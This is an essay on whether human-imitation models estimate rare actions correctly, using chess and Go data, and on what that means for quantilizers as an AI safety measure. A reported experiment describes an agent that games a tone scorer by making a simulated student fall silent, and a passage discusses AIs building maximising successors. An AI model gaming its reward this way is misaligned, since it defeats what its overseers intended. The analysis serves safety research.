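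Maia-3's behaviour at high ratings illustrates the shortage of data. All its training games above 2600 share one bin, so together they count for no more than the games in any 100-point band lower down. Carlson gave the model three positions and raised both players' ratings from 2400 to 3200. In one position, the probability of the most likely move fell from 0.65 to 0.27, a change the training data could hardly justify.

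The best players can differ even from those just below them. Carlson tested an intermediate version of Matilda, trained on many players rated above 2800, on 373 moves from an account attributed to Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. It predicted the moves 5.4% worse than Maia-3 did. After further training on players rated above 3000, Matilda did 6.2% better than Maia-3, and 9.6% better with Carlsen's individual numbers. In this small sample from one player, data on very strong players was a poor guide to an even stronger one.

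Maia-3 accepts ratings up to 5000, although the strongest humans are rated about 3000. It blends two learned settings, one for a rating of zero and one for the level of a strong engine, so it returns a full set of move probabilities even for a player rated 4000. A language model will likewise write a plan in the role of a biologist more capable than anyone alive. No such player or biologist exists, so there are no human frequencies to show whether the probabilities are right.

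## Does a low probability mean that no human could have done it?

No, because a human-imitation model estimates how often people take an action in a given situation, and people could do many things that they hardly ever do. For example, someone who makes one guess at a lock with 10,000 possible codes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it, but someone who tries every code, at five seconds each, will open it within 14 hours.

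The model's estimate is the probability that the network outputs. The real frequency is the share of people in that situation who would take the action. Human reachability is the chance that some person or group, with stated time and tools, would arrive at the action without being shown it. For a single guess at the lock, a good model's estimate and the real frequency are both 1 in 10,000, but anyone with a free day to keep guessing has a close to 100% chance of opening it. The estimate can also differ from the real frequency, and for very rare actions it is hard to tell by how much.

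### Frequencies that nobody has counted

Most positions in Go, like most in chess, occur only once. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that in a database of professional Go games from 1950 to 2021, 99% of opening sequences were new to the record by move 21. Different sequences can lead to the same position, so positions repeat a little more often than sequences, but by move 37 a professional is almost always facing a position that no other professional has faced.

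If nobody in a group took an action, its true frequency could still be as high as about 3 divided by the size of the group, the same limit as for samples from a model. For a group of one person, the exact limit is 95%.

| People who faced the situation, none of whom took the action | Highest frequency that fits the record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

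We can learn almost nothing about how often people would choose a particular move from one game in which the player chose something else. A network's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for that move is an extrapolation.

Counting how often people play low-rated moves, as one could with AlphaGo's test positions, checks such estimates only as a group. The total can be right even if the individual estimates are wrong. Suppose the network gives each of a million moves a probability of 1 in 10,000, and people play 100 of them, as predicted. The total would be the same if 10,000 of those moves had a real frequency of 1 in 100 and people never played the other 990,000, but the network's estimate would then be wrong for every move.

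### Errors that log loss tolerates

Errors of this kind survive training because they barely affect the log loss. If people take an action with frequency p and the model gives it probability m, the error adds this much to the average loss:

p × ln(p/m) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − m))

| How often people take the action | Probability under the model | Added loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 1.61 |
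| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00036 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00009 |
| Never | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |

Rating a common action far too low increases the loss by more than the small Maia-3's entire average loss of 1.387 nats per move. Giving a probability of one in a thousand to an action nobody would take adds less than a thousandth of that average. Being wrong by a factor of 100 about a rare action, in either direction, adds even less.

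The exception is a probability of zero. Under log loss, if a model gives zero probability to something that a person then does, the loss is infinite. A network is therefore safer leaving a little probability on every action, including actions that no person would take.

These small probabilities add up over a long plan. A model that assigns a total probability of 0.1% at each step to actions no human would take has a 63% chance of producing at least one of them in 1,000 steps. An agent that searches for high-scoring actions may choose such actions much more often.

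### Comparing estimates with a known truth

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, made an artificial language with known probabilities. They trained a GPT-2-style model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated whatever it generated as the language, which let them calculate the exact probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on a million generated sentences and compared the new models' estimates with the true probabilities of 500,000 others.

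The new models gave most of these sentences too little probability. Some shortfall was inevitable, because the average shortfall in log-probability on sentences drawn from the true distribution equals the KL divergence, which is above zero for any imperfect model. The shortfall also grew as the sentences became rarer, which is more informative.

The missing probability had gone to garbled sentences rather than common ones. LeBrun and colleagues randomly swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced tokens in the test sentences, up to 30 times each, and found that the model they tested gave the heavily garbled versions too much probability. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the shortfall on genuine sentences, but the improvement levelled off before the shortfall disappeared.

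If imitation models of human behaviour have the same bias, they give too little probability to rare but sensible actions and too much to rare nonsense. Carlson's chess results are consistent with the first error, since Maia-3 gave too little probability to tactical moves that very strong players found by calculating. However, LeBrun and colleagues tested models that were small by current standards, and they acknowledge that real language may be more structured than their artificial one. Their figures are also for whole sentences, in which errors on many tokens accumulate, so they do not show how large the error might be for a single move.

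### Ten thousand people who think alike

Suppose the frequency is known, and each person would choose a certain action one time in 10,000. If 10,000 people face the situation and choose independently, the chance that at least one of them takes the action is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 30,000 people, the chance that at least one of them takes the action is 95%. An action this rare for each person is therefore quite likely to occur somewhere in a large population.

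People who have learned from the same teachers and books do not choose independently. Suppose that in 99 out of 100 similar positions, their training leads every player to reject a certain kind of move, and in the remaining one, each player has a 1% chance of choosing it. The frequency across all the positions is still 1 in 10,000. But for a position picked at random, the chance that at least one of 10,000 players would choose the move is only about 1%, because in the other 99% of positions none of them would.

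Go players share a strong tradition. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. If mirror images and rotations are counted as the same, the games contained only 256 different pairs of first moves by Black and White, and eight of those pairs accounted for 90% of the games.

One influential opinion can change what other professionals play. In 1996 Go Seigen, among the strongest players of the 20th century, criticised a popular eighth move that had a respectable winning record, and professionals soon stopped playing it. Beheim also found that openings varied least in the periods with the most players, and varied more when players belonged to many small communities. This is only a correlation across history, and the rules changed over the same centuries, but it suggests that the number of players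 is a poor guide to the number of independent attempts.

Players also change their traditions without help from machines. In the early 1930s, young Go professionals in Japan, including Go Seigen and Kitani Minoru, abandoned openings that had been standard for generations. Another opening, in which the first two stones go in diagonally opposite corners, disappeared during Japan's Edo period and returned in the late 20th century. A model trained on the games in between would have given it an extremely low probability, even though people played it both before and after that period.

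After losing 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017, Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (Gobet and Sala, 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*). The record of openings is more favourable to humans. Programs that learned without any human games settled on many of the same families of openings as human players, and Beheim says that AlphaGo's play would have looked far stranger to players in 1916 than in 2016. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) cites a replay of 300 years of games in which human moves increasingly matched those of a self-taught program, with a steep rise after 2017.

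People were therefore moving towards the programs' style before the programs existed, so it is plausible that they would eventually have adopted more of it. But this trend is weak evidence about any particular move. Agreement on the first few stones, for instance, is little help in judging whether anyone would have played AlphaGo's shoulder hit at move 37.

### Time, teams and judgement

Most training records for imitation models come from people who had to act quickly. Maia-3, for example, was trained on games with a few minutes per player. Its probabilities describe what someone does under that time limit, which can differ greatly from what the same person would do after a week of study.

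Records of slow moves do not show how much it would help to study a position for longer. In chess, *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (2026) found that the longer players spent on a move, the less likely they were to choose the one an engine rated best. Players may slow down when they are already unsure, so this does not necessarily mean that thinking longer leads to worse moves. A better test would give similar players the same positions but different amounts of time.

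A team of Go players could examine every option for a single move. At most 325 points were open when AlphaGo played move 37, so eight players working 40 hours each could spend nearly an hour on every one. They could not examine every plan of ten moves, because 300 options at each move give about 6 × 10²⁴ sequences. They would have to decide which sequences were worth examining.

Even a team that considers the right move may reject it. Suppose each of ten players independently has a 5% chance of proposing an unusual move. The chance that at least one of them proposes it is about 40%. If the team would accept such a proposal only one time in five, it would play the move about 8% of the time. People guessing the code to the lock don't have this problem, because the lock opens when someone enters the right code. In Go, the benefit of a move may not appear for another hundred moves, so players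 have to rely on judgement, and the commentators misjudged move 37.

Chess grandmasters have had the same difficulty with moves by AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that grandmasters often named AlphaZero's move but did not choose it. In those cases, they had thought of the idea but misjudged it.

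### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The published version of that study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), describes an attempt to teach such ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

The researchers first looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the plans its search preferred from those it rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible chess concept and kept those that another network could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. These filters removed about 98% of the candidates.

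Each grandmaster then tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster's answer matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
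| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Only the first column bears on reachability, since nobody had yet shown the grandmasters anything. They agreed with AlphaZero on a quarter of the puzzles, even though the researchers had selected the concepts for being absent from human play. But someone choosing at random among four plausible moves would also match AlphaZero a quarter of the time, so a matching answer is not good evidence that the player saw the whole plan.

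The improvement suggests that people can learn at least some of these ideas from a few examples. But no comparison group studied ordinary puzzles, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Each concept was tested with about four puzzles before teaching and four after, so a concept that showed no improvement may still be learnable. The filters also favoured teachable concepts, so the study provides little evidence about the many they removed.

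### Improbable ideas and impossible ones

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are merely unlikely from ideas that seem impossible until someone has them. Unlikely ideas combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), Boden compares the surprise they cause to that of an outsider winning a horse race. The deepest surprise comes from changing a "conceptual space", a structured style of thought that people pick up from their culture, such as a school of painting or a theory in chemistry. People who thought in that style could not have had the idea before the change. Boden calls the two types "improbabilist" and "impossibilist" creativity in *Précis of The creative mind* (2010).

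If this distinction is sound, more people or more time should eventually produce an unlikely combination. But they would not produce an idea that everyone's way of thinking excludes unless someone first changed that way of thinking.

Move 37 looks improbable rather than impossible, because it was a standard technique played one line higher than usual.

One of AlphaZero's plans is harder to classify. A grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop somewhere else, let a pawn chase it away, and then retreated to the same square. The detour drew the pawn forward and weakened the defence of Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Without the pawn's advance, that sacrifice would have lost. The plan is an unusual combination of two familiar ideas, provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen. But it also breaks the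 principle that a player should not trade a strong piece for weaker ones, so a player who treated that principle as absolute could not have found it.

Alan Bundy, in a comment on the National Humanities Center essay, argues that the distinction is less sharp than Boden suggests. A rugby team explores new tactics within the rules of the game. The sport's governing body changes those rules, but it is also exploring, in a larger space of possible rules. The governing body therefore has ordinary options that are impossible for the team.

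A simple example puts Bundy's argument in terms of probabilities. Suppose players who follow a certain rule never make a certain move, but one player in 1,000 questions the rule and makes the move one time in ten. The move's overall frequency is then 1 in 10,000. This average again hides how players differ, so an imitation model gives the move the same probability as it would if every player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making it.

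An experiment could tell the two cases apart. If more time and more players from the same tradition do not help people find the move, but a hint such as "consider playing higher than usual" does, then a rule was probably keeping them from considering it. Boden's distinction is useful for predicting what would help people find an idea, but nobody can tell from the probability alone which case applies.

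### What professionals did once they had the programs

Go professionals had seen AlphaGo's games by March 2016, but they could not use the program themselves. The first publicly available program as strong as the best humans was Leela, after an update in February 2017. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021, for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference) used that date to measure how access to such a program affected players.

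Leela Zero, a related program, estimated how much each of the first 30 moves in 25,033 professional games from 2015 to 2019 reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own best move. The average loss was 2.47 percentage points per move before the release and about 0.76 points smaller afterwards, a reduction of 30%. Players under 28 improved by 0.21 to 0.27 points more than older ones.

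The quality of play had been fairly stable until the release, so professionals seem to have learned much less from watching AlphaGo's published games than from being able to analyse any position with a program. Two comparisons support this explanation over a general rise in standards. Players in China and South Korea, where interest in the programs was greater, improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than players in Japan. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) also describes a study in which players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while Korean players in the army, who had no access, did not.

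Better play is not necessarily more unusual. Choi and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to fewer and smaller mistakes. Professionals also trained with Leela Zero, the program used to evaluate their moves, so part of the measured gain may come from learning to play the moves it rates highly.

Shin and colleagues used KataGo to evaluate 5.8 million professional moves from the first 60 moves of each game. They also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database. After AlphaGo, these novel moves came earlier in the game and were much better. Allowing for the player and the stage of the game, they were 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves before AlphaGo and only 0.09 points worse afterwards.

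Memorising the programs' moves cannot explain all of this. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's first choice, but when Shin and colleagues excluded them, the remaining moves still improved by a similar amount. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, and players nearly always face new positions in that part of the game. Shin and colleagues also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, as if those games had come before AlphaGo. Human players' novel moves still came earlier in the game than they had before AlphaGo, so players were not just repeating sequences that the programs had already produced.

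Beheim found a much smaller effect. The mix of first moves changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its earlier level and no new family of openings appeared. The two results are compatible because Beheim's main measure covers only the first two moves of each game. Players can start in the usual way and depart from tradition later.

Professionals thus came to play good moves that a model trained on games before 2016 would probably have rated improbable, including moves that no program had shown them. But they did so after long practice with the programs, so these studies measure what people can learn from machines, not what they would have found alone. Anyone who claims that a human could have done something therefore has to specify whether that human may train with a program first, even one that never shows them the action.

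## Which probability does the quantilizer guarantee depend on?

The guarantee depends on the total probability the base distribution gives to harmful actions, weighted by how much harm each one does. The probability of any single plan doesn't matter, and neither does whether a person could have thought of it. Both points follow from a short proof by Taylor, which covers a single choice. That choice can be a whole plan with thousands of steps, provided the quantilizer ranks complete plans and draws one of them.

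### The bound

Write P(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. An action that fits entirely within the best fraction q gets P(a)/q, one on the boundary gets at most that, and the rest get zero. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q

In the earlier stock-trading example with q = 0.1, the quantilizer gave the market crash a probability of 0.01, equal to its cap. The broad mix of shares was on the boundary and got a probability of 0.70, below its cap of 1.2.

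Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

sum of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of P(a) × c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost. The right side is 1/q times the expected cost of drawing an action from the base distribution. The costs can't be negative, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality.

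Suppose a crash costs 1,000, a few concentrated bets cost 10, a broad mix of shares costs 1, and bonds and cash cost nothing. The base distribution has an expected cost of 1.41. The 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost of 13.6, just under the limit of 14.1.

The proof doesn't use the utility ranking, so the bound holds even if a saboteur wrote the ranking. The bound also holds for every cost function, so designers don't have to list the possible harms or know how bad they are. But they do need a base distribution with a low expected cost.

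### Why no other policy does better

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any policy with this protection.

The proof first shows that the guarantee requires capping each action's probability at 1/q times its probability under the base distribution. Suppose a policy exceeds this cap for some action. Under a cost function that assigns 1 to that action and 0 to all others, the policy's expected cost is more than 1/q times the base distribution's. The policy therefore breaks the guarantee for that cost function.

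The quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any policy that respects the caps. If a policy gives some probability to a low-scoring action while a higher-scoring one is still below its cap, moving probability to the higher-scoring action increases expected utility. Once no such move is possible, every action at the top of the ranking is at its cap, as in the quantilizer.

An action with a base probability of zero has a cap of zero. If an agent ever takes such an action, no multiple of the expected harm under the base distribution limits the agent's expected harm. Carey points out that some methods of combining imitation with optimisation have nearly the same weakness. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of its score and its similarity to people can end up always taking the same action. If the base distribution contains a million equally likely actions, the agent then takes that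 action a million times as often as the base distribution would.

A limit on KL divergence also gives weaker protection, because it restricts an average over actions rather than each action. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 has a divergence of at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. An agent restricted only by that limit could take an action with a base probability of one in a million about 55% of the time, and otherwise behave like the base distribution. The quantilizer could take that action at most 0.1% of the time.

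### The probability of the harmful set

Adding up the caps for all harmful actions gives

Q(harmful set) ≤ P(harmful set)/q

The quantilizer guarantee limits the total probability of a class of actions, so the difficulties of measuring rare classes apply to it. If harmful plans have a total base probability of one in a million and q is 0.001, the quantilizer chooses one of them with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. This limit is the same whether the class contains one plan with a probability of 10⁻⁶ or 10³⁰ plans with a probability of 10⁻³⁶ each.

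| Base probability of harm | Limit at q = 0.1 | Limit at q = 0.01 | Limit at q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | No protection |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |

These are worst cases, which occur when every harmful plan scores well enough to be in the best fraction q. If all the harmful plans score badly, the quantilizer never chooses them. When the base probability of harm is as large as q, the bound allows harm every time.

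The severity of the harm matters as much as its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion dollars and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million both have an expected cost of $1,000, so the bound on expected cost is the same for both.

MIRI applies this reasoning to a worry about AI systems that only aim for a good enough result. Such a system might build a second system that maximises the goal, since that is an effective way to get one. A quantilizer would rarely do this if its base distribution gives the step a very low probability. But if the people in the records routinely hand such tasks to optimising software, the step is ordinary and the bound gives little protection.

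### The limit on usefulness

The same inequality applies to good plans. If a class of brilliant plans has a base probability of 10⁻¹², a quantilizer with q = 0.001 chooses one of them at most one time in a billion. For it to choose a brilliant plan half the time, q would have to be at most 2 × 10⁻¹². With q that small, the limit on harm would stay at one in 1,000 only if the harmful plans had a total base probability of at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

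A quantilizer never changes the relative odds of two plans that both fall entirely within its top fraction q. If harmful plans score as well as brilliant ones, then brilliant plans have to be much more common than harmful ones in the base distribution, and no choice of q can compensate if they aren't.

Small values of q also require a lot of computation. A simple approximation to a quantilizer samples N plans from the base distribution and carries out the one with the highest score. The chance that a harmful plan appears among the samples is at most N times its base probability, so the same bound holds with N in place of 1/q. Matching the bound for q = 0.001 takes 1,000 samples, while q = 2 × 10⁻¹² takes 500 billion.

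A more accurate model can make a quantilizer less useful. With enough information about a person and a situation, a model might give a probability of 0.9999 to what that person will do. The alternatives then have a total probability of 0.0001, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses one of them at most 1% of the time. One could widen the choice by averaging the model's predictions over small changes in the situation, such as the order in which the person sees the options. But this changes the base distribution, and may change its expected harm.

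### When the model is wrong about people

The bound refers to the probabilities that the quantilizer uses, which are the model's. If the model gives harmful actions k times their true human probability, then

Q(harmful set) ≤ k × human probability of the harmful set / q

If people take harmful actions with probability one in a million and q = 0.001, the quantilizer's probability of taking one is at most one in 1,000 with a perfect model. That limit rises to one in 10 if the model overestimates the probability of harmful actions 100-fold. If people never take a harmful action but the model gives it some probability, no finite k describes the error. At q = 0.001, the guarantee gives no protection if the model gives a total probability of 0.001 to harmful actions nobody would take, and training barely penalises an error of that size.

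The bound still holds if the model gives harmful actions too little probability. Giving good actions too little probability makes the quantilizer less useful, but it raises the limit on harm only if the missing probability goes to harmful actions. So the guarantee only requires that the model never give harmful actions too much probability.

Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue that a learned imitator will tend to make this mistake. They analyse an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave. Each hypothesis is a program, and each extra bit of length halves its initial weight. Every hypothesis has a variant that predicts the same behaviour until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts whatever would earn the highest score. The variant's program is only slightly longer. The records contain no case of the event, so the variant fits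 them as well as the original hypothesis does.

If the variant is 20 bits longer, it has about one millionth of the original's weight. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore assigns roughly that probability to maximising the score, even if no person would ever do it. More training data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

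Their experiment used a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, to play a student while a trained agent played the teacher. The agent received more reward when an automatic scorer rated the student's replies as positive in tone. The agent could diverge from Mixtral's predictions by at most 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scorer gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. With 10 nats, the agent used almost all of them to move towards silence and partly succeeded. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of transcript comparisons.

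A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so they conclude that the model probably overestimates the probability of this behaviour. They had no count of real conversations to confirm this, and they acknowledge that current systems were too weak to test the whole theory. Still, silence is a simple pattern whose probability a model might overestimate, and the agent found it without anyone pointing it out.

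### An imitator that underestimates

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator to avoid overestimating the probability of any action. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates (the demonstrator). For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

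Suppose three models are in the set:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ask the demonstrator | – | – | – | 0.2 |

If the set of models includes the true one, the imitator's probability for each action is no higher than the demonstrator's. The same is true of any set of harmful actions, so k is at most 1. It is also true of plans, because a plan's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If a quantilizer used this imitator as its base distribution, the original bound would again hold for the actions it chose itself.

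Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator in a small simulation of a travel agent recommending restaurants to three fussy clients, with about half a million possible models of the agent. At one point, the best-supported model gave a recommendation a probability of 0.22, but another model in the set gave it 0.11, so the imitator used 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. Most steps involved no client request. When there was a recommendation to make, it asked for help about 4% of the time.

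The method is hard to apply outside such a simulation. The true model has to be among those the imitator considers, which is unrealistic for a person. Designers also have to choose a threshold α, the weight a model needs to stay in the set. If the true model starts with weight w, it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. So α must be far below w, but nobody knows w for a real person, and a very low α keeps more models in the set, which makes the imitator ask more questions.

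The proven limit on questions is extremely loose. The sum over time of the cube of the probability of asking has an expected value of at most

number of actions × (24/w + 12) / α³

With ten actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the limit is about 2.4 × 10²⁰. The imitator could ask at every step for longer than anyone will ever run it without exceeding that limit. It did far better in the simulation, but the proof does not guarantee that. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that events very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely over a long run with the imitator, though this bound tightens only slowly as the event becomes rarer.

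The imitator also requires too much computation for realistic sets of models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models could share a mistake. Because the imitator avoids any action that even one plausible model rates as very unlikely, it will rarely propose an unusual plan, even a good one.

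### Experts as the base distribution

A quantilizer is more useful if its base distribution describes experts, because they choose excellent plans more often. But the bound is then relative to the harm that experts do. Experts may be more careful than other people or better able to cause harm, and we can't tell which from their skill alone.

In the invented cases below, q is set so that excellent plans could make up half of the quantilizer's choices.

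| Base distribution | Excellent plans | Harmful plans | q | Limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 0.000002 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Careful experts | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 0.02 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Reckless experts | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 | 1 in 200 |

The careful experts provide the safest base distribution in the table, and the reckless experts provide the least safe. Although the careful experts choose harmful plans 1,000 times as often as people in general, they are a safer base because the quantilizer needs much less selection to find an excellent plan.

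If nobody has measured how much harm the experts do, the quantilizer's chance of harm can still be bounded using the population's. Conditioning on the expert label multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/w, where w is the experts' share of all recorded choices, so the quantilizer's chance of harm is at most the population's chance divided by w × q. With w = 0.001 and q = 0.01, that allows a 100,000-fold increase. This bound also assumes that the model's expert probabilities are accurate, which is hardest to check for a small group.

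### Hidden benefits as well as hidden costs

The bound limits costs, but designers care about overall performance. Carey divides performance into the score that the designers wrote down and a hidden part that the score leaves out. Suppose the people in the records lose at most L on average through the hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least

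expected score − L/q

Here is the result for the stock trader, with the expected utilities from the earlier example as scores and L = 1:

| q | Expected score | Largest expected hidden loss | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 23.3 | 1 | 22.3 |
| 0.5 | 36.7 | 2 | 34.7 |
| 0.15 | 52.3 | 6.7 | 45.6 |
| 0.1 | 53.4 | 10 | 43.4 |
| 0.03 | 61.3 | 33.3 | 28.0 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

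The guarantee is best at q = 0.15, where the quantilizer draws only from the three share-trading actions, including the crash. As q falls below 0.15, the possible hidden loss grows faster than the score.

The guarantee weakens if actions can also have hidden benefits, because those benefits can offset larger harms in the human average. If an action's hidden benefit can be as large as b, the largest expected hidden loss rises to (L + (1 − q) × b)/q. With L = 1 and q = 0.1, increasing b from 0 to 5 raises it from 10 to 55.

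Carey also proved that quantilization is not the best choice under other assumptions. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits do not, either pure imitation or taking the highest-scoring action has the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee, because any other policy takes some action more often than people do and another less often. A huge hidden loss on the first action and a huge hidden benefit on the second could leave the human average unchanged while making the policy's average much worse.

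Of Carey's three simulated tasks, only a pinball game met the condition for the quantilizer guarantee, because its hidden part was a penalty for trapping the ball. Quantilizers did best on a different task, the hopping robot. This does not contradict the theory, because the guarantee is only a lower limit, but meeting the condition poorly predicted where quantilization would help. The experiments also used learned approximations of quantilizers, which the theorem does not cover.

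Taylor recognised that hidden benefits could be a serious problem. According to MIRI, quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. That may be true of everyday life, where catching a later train can change whom a person meets, with large effects decades afterwards. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden cost of 1,001. People lose only 0.5 on average, but a quantilizer whose best-scoring actions all came from the harmful half would lose 1,001.

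One reply is that this should not happen if the score is unrelated to the hidden effects, because the quantilizer would then draw equally from both halves and lose 0.5 on average, as people do. This reply is good for effects that nobody can foresee. It is less convincing if the system can foresee them, or if the score improves when the system sacrifices something valuable that the designers left out of the score. It also gives up the proof's main attraction, that the proof needs no assumption about how the score relates to the harm.

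Another reply is to use quantilizers only for narrow tasks in which large hidden benefits are unlikely. The pinball game is such a task, but it is much harder to show that running a company or planning medical research is one.

### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short output?

Another objection is that quantilizers add little to the old safety idea of restricting an AI system's output, because a quantilizer is roughly equivalent to an optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. That is about 10 bits for q = 0.001 and about 20 for q = one in a million. A short output can still be dangerous if, for example, it is an instruction to run a harmful program.

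The argument that the optimizer does at least as well starts with a fixed, random-looking list of plans from the base distribution. About one in 1,000 of these plans is in the best 0.1%, so the first 5,000 almost certainly include one. The optimizer can specify that plan by its position on the list, which takes about 12 bits.

The argument that the quantilizer does at least as well assumes that the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions. If a plan with an n-bit description has probability about 2⁻ⁿ, the best plan with a 10-bit description has probability about one in 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 will then choose that plan or one that scores at least as well.

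Even if the equivalence held, a limit on optimisation could still be worthwhile. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that maximise an imperfect measure of how good an outcome is. Under the conditions of its theorem, random or simple behaviour is safe and a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe, but limiting the agent's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results. Designers would still have to find the right amount, and the theorem does not show that limiting output length is a good way to limit capability.

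The equivalence is much weaker when the base distribution is human behaviour. The first half of the argument still works if the optimizer has access to the human-imitation model. But an optimizer that can only pick from a list of 5,000 humanlike plans is about as safe as a quantilizer with q = 1/5,000. The reason is the same as for the sampling method described earlier.

The second half fails because a plan can be easy to describe even if people almost never do it. "Send the same message a billion times" is a short description. If people would do this with probability 10⁻³⁰, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 does it with probability at most 10⁻²⁷. An optimizer that may output any short program could send the messages whenever doing so scored best.

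A learned model of human behaviour may restore some of the equivalence. The idealised imitator that Cohen and colleagues analyse gives extra probability to simple behaviour in new situations, because simple hypotheses start with more weight. So a quantilizer based on it could choose a simple, inhuman plan much more often than one based on the true human probabilities. The objection is strongest where the model has the least evidence about what people do.

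## What happens to the guarantee when departures are limited move by move?

The quantilizer bound of 1/q applies to a single choice, which may be a whole plan. Many systems act one move at a time, and limiting each move is much easier than ranking complete plans. But the factors multiply across moves, so if every move may be up to twice as likely as it would be for a human, a plan of two moves may be up to four times as likely, and a plan of ten moves up to about a thousand times as likely.

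Taylor illustrated this with two separate games. In each game the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number, and the base distribution makes all numbers equally likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.125 can treat the two numbers as one choice and draw from the best 12.5% of pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5. Or it can quantilize each game separately, so that both numbers are always at least 0.875.

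Under the base distribution, both numbers fall in that range one time in 64. Suppose all the harm comes from such pairs. The quantilizer that chooses pairs produces one of them an eighth of the time, which is 8 times the base rate and the most the bound allows. The quantilizer that treats the games separately produces one every time, which is 64 times the base rate.

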